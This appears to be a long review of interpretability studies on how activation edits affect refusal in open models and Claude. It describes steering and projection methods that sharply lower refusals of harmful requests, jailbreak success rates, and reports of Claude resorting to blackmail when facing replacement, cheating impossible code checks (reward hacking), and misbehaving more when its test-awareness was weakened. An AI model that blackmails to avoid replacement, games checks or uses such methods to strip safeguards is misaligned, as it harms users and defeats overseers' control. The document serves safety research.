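OLMo-3 is also an odd model to base an account of refusal on. It refused only about 17% of the most severe requests on a scale that ran from help with a monthly budget to help with laundering money, though it refused about 60% of another set of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson takes the weak response to bad intentions as a sign that the model's refusals depend on obvious cues of harm, which is plausible. The weak response also means that the main causal test used a model whose refusals track wrongdoing unusually poorly.

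### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Llama 3.1 8B uses much more moral content than OLMo-3 when refusing. Its refusal transfer was 0.85 and its judgment transfer 0.79, so it did not show the gap between the two seen in OLMo-3. A single harm direction gave 0.59, which is substantial but leaves much to be explained by other moral content.

The choice of layer matters for this comparison because the models seem to decide at different depths. Swapping harmful content for harmless content changed Llama's refusal reading at layers 8, 12 and 14 but barely changed it at layer 16. The decision was apparently already fixed by then, so a test at layer 16 would miss what it had depended on. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared both models at layer 12.

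| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer from harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Qwen's judgment figure is its refusal transfer plus the 0.12 gap that the paper reports. At the matched layer, OLMo-3's refusal transfer is 0.43 instead of 0.24, and its gap between judgment and refusal shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10. The models still differ by about a factor of two, but the headline figures overstate the difference. The author also chose the exact layer from a range of defensible options.

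Llama's broad dependence could be a dependence on several kinds of harm. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the moral content behind its refusals lay along four harm directions. These captured 0.21 of it, while four directions built from positive and negative sentiment captured 0.24. Harm therefore explained this content no better than sentiment did, and neither explained most of it. The result is also weak evidence that editing valence could affect Llama's refusals.

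The result for Qwen2.5 7B is unresolved, somewhere between those for OLMo-3 and Llama. Its refusal transfer had an interval of 0.42 to 0.69, and the gap between judgment and refusal had an interval of −0.04 to 0.25, from just 19 pairs. The data are hard to reconcile with refusal that uses only the single harm direction, since that reading held in only 0.6% of the statistical resamples. The broad reading was the leading alternative, at 44%.

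For GPT-OSS 20B, the evidence is only correlational. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Changes in the content of its reasoning could also switch the model from refusing to complying, or the reverse. No intervention on a single direction removed its refusals while keeping its output coherent.

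How a model is trained to refuse affects its refusal direction, so these differences are not necessarily fixed properties of model families. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen to refuse by three methods. One had the model imitate good replies, another taught it to prefer good replies to bad ones, and the third added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The first two gave fairly similar directions, while the reasoning method's direction was distinct from theirs in all three families. The contrast between OLMo-3 and Llama may therefore come from how their developers trained them to refuse, and retraining Llama may change what its refusals depend on.

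### Removing refusal and testing moral judgment

If refusal and moral judgment share content in Llama, removing one should damage the other. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models and tested their moral judgment on 48 forced-choice scenarios.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.875 | 0.812 | −3 |
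| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.604 | −7 |

The changes in OLMo-3 and Qwen were within the range that random edits produced. Llama's change fell outside that range, since random edits of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747. The damage also came before the loss of refusal. At half strength, Llama already gave four fewer correct answers but still refused 90% of harmful requests. A loss of seven answers out of 48 is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it, because random edits did not produce a similar loss and the damage grew steadily with the strength of the edit.

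The cosine between the refusal and judgment directions would not have predicted this. At the template token before the answer, it was 0.32 in Qwen, 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama, so based on the cosine alone, Llama should have been affected least.

This experiment removes refusal and measures the effect on morality. The edit that fixes grammar ratings instead suppresses morality, and the safety worry is that this could also remove refusal. One concept can influence another without being influenced by it, as morality does with grammar ratings.

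Reblitz-Richardson ran a smaller test that comes closest to directly testing the argument that moral edits weaken safety. The test projected out OLMo-3's judgment direction at one layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, which is evidence against the argument. The model refused 12 requests it had previously answered and answered none it had previously refused. Projecting out five random directions instead changed nothing.

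It is weak evidence, though, because the edit may have removed very little moral judgment. Accuracy on moral questions barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.758. Cho and colleagues had a similar problem with single ablation. Reversing the judgment direction might have affected OLMo-3's refusals quite differently.

Projecting out the refusal direction at one layer raised refusals to 78, with 33 requests changing from an answer to a refusal and 17 changing the other way. The outputs were coherent, so the model had not broken down. An edit at a single layer can evidently have the opposite effect from the one its name suggests. The edit in *Value Entanglement* also acts at a single layer, so it is difficult to predict even whether it raises or lowers refusals.

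### Harm in the middle layers, refusal at the end

A study of Sarvam-30B, which handles English and several Indian languages, supports the third premise more directly. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, an intervention showed that harm detection is connected to refusal, even though the directions for harm and refusal are nearly perpendicular.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports an experiment on harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered. Strengthening the harm direction at a middle layer while the model wrote each token of its reply turned 65% of these replies into refusals, compared with 4% of the replies to harmless requests. A random direction of the same size turned about 13% of the replies to harmful requests into refusals. Adding the refusal direction read from the later point where the model writes its verdict did not reliably produce refusals.

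Strengthening the harm signal during a single pass through the network was not enough to cause a refusal. The extra push toward refusal faded within about two layers and never reached the output. The push had to recur as the model generated its reply, which suggests that the harm signal acts through a series of intermediate computations. This is how the harm direction can influence refusal even though it is perpendicular to the refusal direction. An edit could therefore change refusals without altering the refusal direction, by changing the harm signal that comes before it.

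The study added to the harm signal but did not remove it, so it shows that a stronger signal can cause refusal but not that refusal fails without the signal. The evidence about repeated steps comes from one reasoning model. A second model, which did not reason before answering, had a similar arrangement of late components that promote or oppose refusal, but the researchers did not repeat this part of the test on it.

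Other measurements place the harm and refusal directions much closer together. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the cosine between them was 0.76 to 0.97 of the attainable maximum in the models where it could estimate both. Some of this overlap may arise because both directions come from nearly the same requests. But if the overlap is real, damage to the harm signal would affect refusal even more directly in these models than in Sarvam-30B.

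*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* shows that in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a late signal for the model's persona, as well as harm, affects whether a refusal appears in the reply.

### What to expect from a moral edit

Nobody has suppressed moral content across these models and counted refusals, so these predictions are inferred from the swapping experiments. If an edit erased all 16 moral directions, matched harmful and harmless requests would no longer differ along them. The difference in their refusal readings should then shrink by roughly the transfer, which is about a quarter of the difference in OLMo-3 at layer 16, half in Qwen2.5 and most of it in Llama. This assumes that the effects of the moral and non-moral parts add up, which was approximately true in OLMo-3, where the separate effects summed to 1.10 times the full effect.

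Editing one direction should cause a smaller loss, since the first moral direction alone had a refusal transfer of only 0.03 in OLMo-3. Double ablation would double any loss. A smaller difference in the reading also may not reduce refusals proportionally.

Suppressing moral content should therefore reduce refusal only slightly in a model like OLMo-3, where refusal uses a small part of that content, and more in one like Llama. Qwen2.5 7B, the main model in the study of grammar and price ratings, falls in between with a transfer of 0.54, so developers have no good reason to assume that the edit is safe.

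This prediction concerns moral content other than harm, so it may not apply to the direction that Cho and colleagues reversed, which probably contains a lot of harm-related content. A model whose refusals depend on a narrow harm cue is well protected from edits that miss the cue, but it has less other moral content to rely on if an edit alters the cue. Reversing that direction could therefore do more damage in OLMo-3 than in Llama.

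## Experiments that shift a model's valence and arousal

The direction that Cho and colleagues reversed probably separates unpleasant texts from pleasant ones as well as bad deeds from good ones. If refusal depends on how pleasant a text is, reversing the direction could change refusals even if the model still recognises harm. No experiment has tested this possibility with that direction, but researchers have shifted models' activations along directions for valence and for particular emotions and measured how the models behaved. Most of these experiments add or subtract a fixed amount of a direction rather than projecting it out.

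### Fitting the two axes

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, but anger has higher arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues looked for both scales in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models.

1. For each of 27 emotions, they took the difference of means between texts that people had labelled with it and neutral texts. This gave 27 emotion vectors at each layer.
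2. They asked the model to rate the name of each emotion for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. Llama gave joy 0.90 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.
3. They found the main ways in which the 27 vectors differ from one another, known as principal components.
4. They fitted the weighted sum of components that best predicted the ratings. One set of weights defines a valence axis and another an arousal axis, and the researchers made the two perpendicular.

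In Llama, positions along the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. A fit to 27 points can easily look better than it is, so a test on 44,728 human-rated words is more informative. In that test, the correlation was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that a word's arousal depends heavily on context.

Steering on neutral prompts supported the arousal axis better than the valence axis. Adding the arousal axis raised the arousal of the model's text and barely changed how pleasant it was. Valence was less cleanly isolated, because steering in either direction along its axis also raised arousal.

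### What steering did to refusal

Sun and colleagues then steered the models along each axis as the models answered test requests, and a separate classifier counted refusals. The requests included harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from XSTest and OKTest that look suspicious. Refusing a harmless request is a false refusal. The table shows results for Llama.

| Requests | Push | Refusals before | Refusals after |
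|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (XSTest) | More pleasant, moderate | 8% | 2% |
| Harmless (XSTest) | Less pleasant, moderate | 8% | 55% |
| Harmless (XSTest) | Less arousal, strong | 8% | 86% |
| Harmless (OKTest) | Less arousal, strong | 20% | 86% |
| Harmful (HarmBench) | More arousal, moderate | 87% | 60% |
| Harmful (HarmBench) | More arousal, strong | 87% | 5% |

Arousal had a more consistent effect than valence. Refusals rose on all three sets when arousal was lowered and fell when it was raised. Valence had a clear effect on XSTest but a less consistent one on the other sets at the same strengths. Nine random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points at any strength, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the results.

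The fall in refusals from 87% to 5% overstates how compliant the model became. At that strength, 29% to 71% of outputs under arousal steering were incoherent, and an incoherent reply is neither a refusal nor compliance. Strong steering toward negative valence made 84% to 94% of outputs incoherent. Weaker steering kept incoherence below 2% but had a much smaller effect on refusals. A small increase in arousal lowered the refusal rate on HarmBench from 86.5% to 82.5%.

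The effects in Qwen3 were also much smaller. The steering strength that nearly ended Llama's refusals lowered the refusal rates of the two Qwen3 models by only 2 or 2.5 percentage points, from 89.5%. At almost seven times that strength, both models still refused 67% of harmful requests. At that point, 17% of the smaller model's output was incoherent, compared with less than 1% of the larger model's. The larger model therefore provides the best evidence here that steering along an emotional axis can lower a model's refusals without making its output incoherent.

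Random directions are a limited control because they don't represent anything in particular. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used a stricter control to test whether valence steering changes a model's choices. It compared valence with directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, which had smaller effects than valence in the five models that showed the valence effect. The same comparison would show whether refusal responds to arousal in particular or to many meaningful directions.

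When Sun and colleagues added whole emotion vectors to Llama, all six that they tried raised refusals of harmful requests, which valence and arousal alone also don't easily explain. Even excitement raised refusals, although the model had rated it as very pleasant and more activated than any other emotion, which should have made refusals less likely. The vectors may all raise refusals because each one contrasts emotional text with neutral text, so they share a component for being emotional at all. Step 3 uses only the differences among the emotions, so it discards this shared component. A moral direction probably contains little of it too, because both good and bad deeds are emotional.

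Emotion in a user's words can also change refusals. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. Qwen3 8B then failed to give a real answer to 22.9% of harmless requests, up from 5.7%, sometimes offering comfort instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, that rate rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Both models still refused nearly all harmful requests.

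This agrees with the finding that negative valence causes false refusals. But distress is a high-arousal state, and in the steering experiments raising arousal reduced refusals. Either the valence of distress outweighs its arousal, or the models respond to something else about a distressed user, such as an apparent need for reassurance.

### The words that begin a refusal

Sun and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why emotional steering changes refusal, which they call lexical mediation. A model chooses each word by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The score is roughly the dot product of the final activation h with an output vector w for that token. Adding a multiple a of a direction v changes the score by

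a(w·v)

Steering along v makes tokens more likely if their output vectors point partly along v, and less likely if they point the other way. If "can't" and "sorry" lie toward the unpleasant end of the valence axis and "Here" and "Yes" toward the pleasant end, steering toward pleasant makes the words that begin a helpful answer more likely.

The opening words "I can't" appeared in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its helpful answers, while "Here" appeared in 19% of the helpful ones. A moderate increase in arousal cut the odds of a refusal word by a factor of nearly 280 on average, but a refusal word was still the most likely opening for 68% of harmful requests, down from 91%. Most refusals evidently have a wide margin, so an edit can weaken them a great deal before the behaviour changes.

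To test whether refusals depend on these words, Sun and colleagues chose 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying. They recorded the tokens' scores at the start of each reply and held them at those values for the rest of the reply. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Doing the same with 21 random tokens did not change the refusal rate. When the researchers also lowered arousal slightly, holding the typical tokens' scores constant reduced refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%.

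Sun and colleagues conclude that both refusal and the effect of steering work through these tokens. The evidence about steering is less convincing. Lowering arousal raised refusals by 3.5 points when the scores were free to change and by 18 points when they were fixed, so fixing them didn't remove the effect. That result could still fit their explanation if the recorded scores already included the effect of steering. The random tokens are also a weak control, because the typical tokens include "I", and fixing the score of such a common word could disrupt a reply much more than fixing the score of a rare one.

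Another problem is that the output vectors for refusal and compliance tokens differ on average by 0.023 along the valence axis but only about 0.007 along the arousal axis. If these differences were the whole mechanism, valence should affect refusal more than arousal does. Sun and colleagues accept that steering may also work in other ways, such as through planning or attention.

If the explanation is even partly right, a model can refuse less often without getting worse at recognizing harm. It could represent a request as dangerous and still begin its reply with "Here", because the edit has changed the probabilities for the first word. Sun and colleagues have not shown that this happened, since they did not ask the steered models whether the requests were harmful. The reply-inversion test makes it plausible, because adding the refusal direction in that test seemed to change the model's choice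 of words but not its judgment.

Reversing the moral direction would move a request about something terrible toward the pleasant end of the valence axis, which might be enough to make the model start with "Here" instead of "I can't". A developer who saw refusals fall would not know whether the model had stopped recognizing harm or had only become less likely to open with a refusal. In the second case, a detector that uses the harm signal would still work.

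In Llama, steering within the plane of the valence and arousal axes changed refusals substantially, even though the refusal direction lies at 86.5° to that plane (a cosine of about 0.06). A small overlap with the refusal direction would therefore not rule out an effect on refusals.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic has studied emotional steering in a much larger model, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The main differences among the resulting vectors again corresponded to valence and arousal.

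The experiments tested whether the vectors affected two kinds of misconduct. In the blackmail test, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. In the other test, the model has to write code that passes impossible checks. It can admit that it can't, or it can cheat the checks, which researchers call reward hacking.

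| Edit | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" added | 72% | about 70% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | about 5% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | about 10% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | about 65% |

Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The edits in the reward-hacking test were twice as strong as those in the blackmail test. The blackmail test also used an earlier version of the model, because the final version was too often aware that it was being tested.

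Valence alone can't explain the blackmail results, because adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both made blackmail less common. Subtracting the nervousness vector made blackmail more common, and the model expressed few of the moral reservations it usually voices even when it blackmails. Of these results, this one is closest to the worry about moral edits, because weakening an unpleasant signal seems to have removed some of the model's hesitation.

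Adding the vector for a positive emotion ("happy", "loving" or "calm") made the model more sycophantic. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unedited model politely disagreed. With the "loving" vector added, the model called this ability "a profound gift". Subtracting these vectors reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

Sofroniew and colleagues observed that the "angry" vector was active during refusals of harmful requests, but they did not measure how steering affected those refusals. In one conversation, a user wanted to increase spending in a mobile game among young, lower-income players who already spent heavily. The vector was active while the model worked out who would suffer, and weaker once it had declined. This is a correlation, and the activation may be a by-product of recognising the harm. Still, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing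 all negative emotion might leave a model unable to recognise or respond to "genuinely concerning situations".

Later results from Claude Mythos Preview suggest that calm can also make a model less safe. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of its April 2026 system card (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks). Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Calm reduced blackmail in another Claude model, so developers can't assume that a shift toward pleasant states will make every behaviour safer or every behaviour worse.

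The same system card reports that an edit unrelated to emotion did increase cooperation with misuse. In an early version of the model, Anthropic weakened three vectors related to the model's awareness of being tested or monitored. Misconduct rose moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with human misuse and little change in deception or power-seeking. Control vectors made from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or insignificant effects. Weakening a direction that isn't about harm can therefore make a model more willing to assist with misuse.

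### Removing a direction for pain

*The Pain Axis* is the only one of these studies to include a large test of removal. It first tested the effect of adding a pain direction to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to stop routinely denying that it had feelings. The model had to choose between a button that deleted a user's poems and family photos and one that did nothing. It never chose deletion without steering, but chose it 75% of the time with the pain direction added and 13% of the time with a random direction of the same size.

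With another pair of buttons, the model chose between carrying out a harmful request and declining it. It chose to carry it out 9% of the time without steering and 60% with pain added. Steering with random directions produced 41%, which means much of the increase came from disturbing the model rather than from pain specifically.

These results seem to conflict with those from Llama, where steering toward unpleasantness made the model refuse more. However, the experiments used different models, and the pain direction is not the same as the valence axis. The answer format may also matter. In the button task, the model can reply only with the name of a button, so "I can't" isn't an available answer and changing the odds of refusal words can't prevent harm.

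The steered model also showed no clear preference for harm. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The edit disrupted its choices between harmful and harmless options without reducing its accuracy on factual questions.

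The removal experiment covered 25 models, each in nine conditions. One left the model unedited. The others removed the following:

- a pain direction built from sentences with a fixed template
- a pain direction built from more natural sentences
- both pain directions
- a direction for negative emotion
- a direction for fear
- both pain directions and negative emotion
- both pain directions and fear
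- a random direction

The researchers mainly built the projection into the models' weights. When they removed a single direction, they confirmed that the component along it was zero at every layer. They then gave the models 100 conversations in which the user was hostile, for example by insulting the model or repeatedly rejecting its work.

In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially unchanged. The exception was the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest assistant model in the study, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. When a user told it "You think nothing. You feel nothing," it replied that it was glad the user was enjoying the humour. It did this in 6 of 100 conversations after losing the first pain direction, 17 after losing the second, and 26 after losing both. It never did this before editing, or after losing the fear direction, the negative emotion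 direction or a random direction.

*The Pain Axis* interprets the 24 null results cautiously. The unedited models had shown no distress in reply to neutral prompts, and they mostly answered the hostile users by agreeing or by stating that an AI has no feelings, so there was no distress for the removal to eliminate. The direction might also affect processes that don't show up in what the model writes.

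The null results are even less informative about refusal, because none of the 100 conversations came from a set of harmful requests. The Gemma result is at least relevant to recognition, since the model seems to have misread a hostile situation as friendly. A similar mistake about a dangerous request would be serious, but one small model's replies to insults are weak evidence that it would happen.

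### Why adding is weak evidence about removing

Steering and removal can change a model's activations by very different amounts. Suppose the activations normally have pain scores between −2 and 2. Adding 10 gives scores between 8 and 12, which the model may never have encountered in training. Projecting out the direction sets every score to 0, a change of at most 2. In *The Pain Axis*'s steering tests on neutral prompts, the pain vector was about 60% as long as the activations it was added to. An effect from a vector that large doesn't show that the model's ordinary pain signal has a weaker version of the same effect.

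In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered models toward emotions. Steering toward joy made the text slightly less coherent, but steering toward anger produced extremely profane and often degenerate output. They suggest that steering may have pushed the activations into regions the model had never encountered. Behaviour in those regions may be weak evidence of how the model normally uses the steering direction.

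Subtracting a fixed amount can push a score well past zero, so it isn't removal either. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted "calm", the model produced panicked text, which looks more like an opposite state than a lack of calm.

As with the harm direction in Sarvam-30B, changing a behaviour by adding a direction doesn't show that the behaviour normally depends on that direction. Refusal could respond to a push along the valence axis and still work without that axis if the harm signal reaches it by another route.

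The steering results are more relevant to double ablation than to projecting out, because double ablation acts like strong steering on texts that were already far from neutral. It would push a request that resembles the atrocities in the bad set far toward the good, and probably pleasant, end. That shift in pleasantness could weaken refusals of some of the worst requests, in addition to any damage to the harm signal.

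## Safety losses from edits made for other purposes

Researchers have counted refusals after edits with harmless aims, such as making a model reply in a fixed format or state fewer falsehoods. Several of these edits led models to answer harmful requests they had previously refused. If only certain directions cause this, a developer can look for a safer one, but if any disturbance of the activations weakens refusal, every edit carries some risk.

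### Steering for compliance and for JSON

Steering externalities are safety losses caused by steering a model to be more useful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term and tested two such edits on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, open models from 2023 and 2024.

The researchers made one edit to reduce false refusals, steering the models along a direction that separates complying from refusing, which they computed from harmless instructions only. They made the other to get replies in JSON, a text format that other software can read, using the difference of means between queries with and without a request for JSON. Both edits had the effects a developer would want.

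| Model | Harmless requests refused, before | After compliance steering | Valid JSON, before | After JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 6% | 61% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 1% | 69% | 81% |

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Both edits increased the share of harmful answers in all three models. Compliance steering raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B.

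The compliance result is not very surprising. A direction that separates complying from refusing is probably close to a refusal direction, even if it was derived from harmless instructions, and the edit applied to every request. The JSON result is more worrying because the edit had nothing to do with refusal or harm.

The JSON edit also resembles a moral edit more than its name suggests. If j is the JSON direction, the edit replaces an activation h with

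h − (h·j)j + z·j

This edit projects out j and then adds back the same amount, z, for every text, where z is the average among queries that ask for JSON. The edit led Llama 2 to answer about one in nine harmful requests, although it only partly consists of removal and j has no obvious moral content.

Both edits also made automated attacks more successful. An attack called CoP succeeded on 77% of the harmful requests against the unedited Llama 2, 89% after JSON steering and 95% after compliance steering. Success rates for two other attacks, PAIR and TAP, rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest rise is two more harmful answers.

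### First words and a smaller margin

Xiong and colleagues give two explanations for the losses. The first is that steering mainly changes how a reply begins. They compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to each token in 125 harmful replies. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and soon became similar. Once a reply has opened with "Sure" or a curly bracket instead of "Sorry", the model tends to keep complying. Work on valence and arousal steering also found that refusals depend heavily on their opening words.

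The other explanation is that steering shrinks the margin by which a harmful request exceeds the model's threshold for refusing. If u is a harm direction, adding a·v to an activation changes its harm reading by the same amount, a(u·v), for every request. For example, a model that refuses above 2 might have a reading of 4.06 for a harmful request and −0.30 for a harmless one. Steering that lowers every reading by 2.5 leaves the gap between them at 4.36, but the harmful request's reading falls to 1.56, so the model answers it. Ablating the moral direction could instead narrow the gap, which would be harder to correct by moving the threshold.

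The direct evidence for a smaller margin is weak. Xiong and colleagues projected the activations into two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts distances. In this projection, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed into the harmless region under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. Compliance steering did much more damage despite the similar figures, so crossing into that region poorly predicts what the model will do.

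### Truthfulness at the expense of refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a similar loss after edits intended to make Llama 3 8B more truthful. Two methods, ITI and TruthX, improved the model's factual accuracy but also made it answer more harmful requests. To test how the trade-off varied with edit strength, the researchers trained a small add-on to give false answers, extracted a direction from it, and steered the model in the opposite direction. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and harmful answers on two sets of requests.

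| Strength | Truthfulness score | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Truthfulness rose fairly steadily from strength 1 onward, while refusal held up through strength 2 and collapsed at strength 3. One would expect this if most refusals have a comfortable margin that a strong enough edit uses up. A developer who tested only strength 2 would have had little warning of the collapse.

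Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the weaker refusal after a truthfulness edit to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. When they suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model answered more harmful requests. This confirms that those heads support refusal, but it doesn't show that the truthfulness edit weakened refusal through its effect on them.

Some of the gain may also come from the model being more willing to answer, rather than more truthful. In the paper's example, the aligned model declines a loaded question about race and crime, while the "truthful" reply gives crime rates of 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,344.9 per 100,000, which look invented. If an edit makes a model more willing to answer in general, fewer refusals are part of its main effect rather than a side effect.

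### How well overlap with refusal predicts the damage

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a general rule about how steering affects safety. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They then counted the models' harmful answers to 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark.

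Steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points when the harmful request was direct. The changes were much larger under two simple attacks, prefix injection and refusal suppression, ranging from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. The effect of steering toward a trait was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. Steering toward sycophancy made harmful answers more common, as one might expect, but steering toward coordinating with other AIs made them less common.

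The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on harmful answers under prefix injection much better. The correlation was between −.92 and −.95 in five of the six models, but only .15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. In Qwen2.5 7B, each 0.1 decrease in cosine went with an extra 12.5 points of harmful answers per unit of steering strength, compared with 19 points in Qwen2.5 32B.

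To test whether the steering vectors' overlap with the refusal direction caused the damage, Li and colleagues projected that direction out of each vector before adding the vector to the activations. This reduced the average effect on harmful answers by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest.

The overlap therefore predicts the damage very well but accounts for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal uses several directions, so removing one leaves others exposed, and that later layers can recreate the removed component. Alternatively, the cosine may be a marker for something else that varies among the traits, such as a general readiness to agree. The correlations use only about nine steering vectors per model, so such a confound would be hard to detect.

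Taking the refusal component out of a moral edit might therefore leave most of a safety problem in place.

Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models give fewer harmful answers, but it also sharply increased their refusals of harmless requests. Steering toward self-awareness led to more harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests. The vectors seem to have changed how readily the models refused requests in general, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

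### The direction or the disturbance

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering models along random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. This is evidence against the idea that these losses depend on what a direction represents. In the largest test, with 1,000 random directions and 100 harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 1%, so the steering had not simply broken the model.

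They also tried 1,000 meaningful directions from a sparse autoencoder, representing concepts such as brand identity or verbs expressing possibility. In Llama, these produced harmful answers at the same average rate, 4.6%. The directions that produced harmful answers had cosine similarities near zero with the refusal direction, which is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations that Li and colleagues found.

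In the paper, 817 of the 1,000 features caused at least one harmful answer. This count mostly restates the average rate of 4.6%, at which a typical feature would cause four or five harmful answers across 100 requests. It doesn't show that each of the 817 features is dangerous in its own way.

Other experiments found that random directions did little or nothing, which is why many researchers use them as a control. Miao and colleagues found that steering along refusal-related directions changed refusals more than matched random controls did. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters decline questions they can't answer. Random directions had no effect as long as the edit was shorter than the activation. With longer edits, one of three random directions removed some refusals.

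| Source | Model | Random edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Added, large | Harmful answers rose from 0% to 4.6% on average |
| *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | Llama 3.1 8B | Added, several sizes | Refusal rates changed by at most 2 or 3 points |
| Kazei | Small models | Added, shorter than the activation | No change |
| Kazei | Small models | Added, longer than the activation | One direction in three removed some refusals |
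| *The Pain Axis* | Qwen2.5 32B | Added, as large as the pain vector | Harmful choices rose from 9% to 41% |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | Sarvam-30B | Added during the reply | About 13% of harmful answers became refusals |
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3 7B | Projected out at one layer | No change |

Two groups' results for Llama 3.1 8B are closer than their conclusions suggest. One group measured changes of up to 2 or 3 points and called them negligible, while the other measured an average change of 4.6 points and called it a safety failure. The second group also used requests that the unedited model always refused, so any change had to reduce safety.

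The result from Sarvam-30B supports this reading. Those requests were also harmful, but the model had already answered them, and the random direction produced refusals. A disturbance may therefore disrupt whichever response the model was about to give, rather than push it specifically toward compliance.

The size of the edits explains much of the remaining difference. In their largest test, Korznikov and colleagues added vectors at least half as long as a typical activation. Projecting out a random direction is a far smaller change. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/√4096 of its length, so removing it changes the activation by about 1.6% of its length, and double ablation changes it by about 3%. Given such small changes, it is unsurprising that projecting out five random directions left OLMo-3's refusals unchanged.

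The effect also depends on the model and the layer. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering caused more harmful answers in early and middle layers than in late ones, and reversing the moral direction improved ratings most in the middle layers. Larger edits are not always more harmful, because the output eventually breaks down. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that vectors taken from models trained on a narrow unsafe task caused misconduct on unrelated topics. The misconduct increased with steering strength at first, then declined as the output degenerated.

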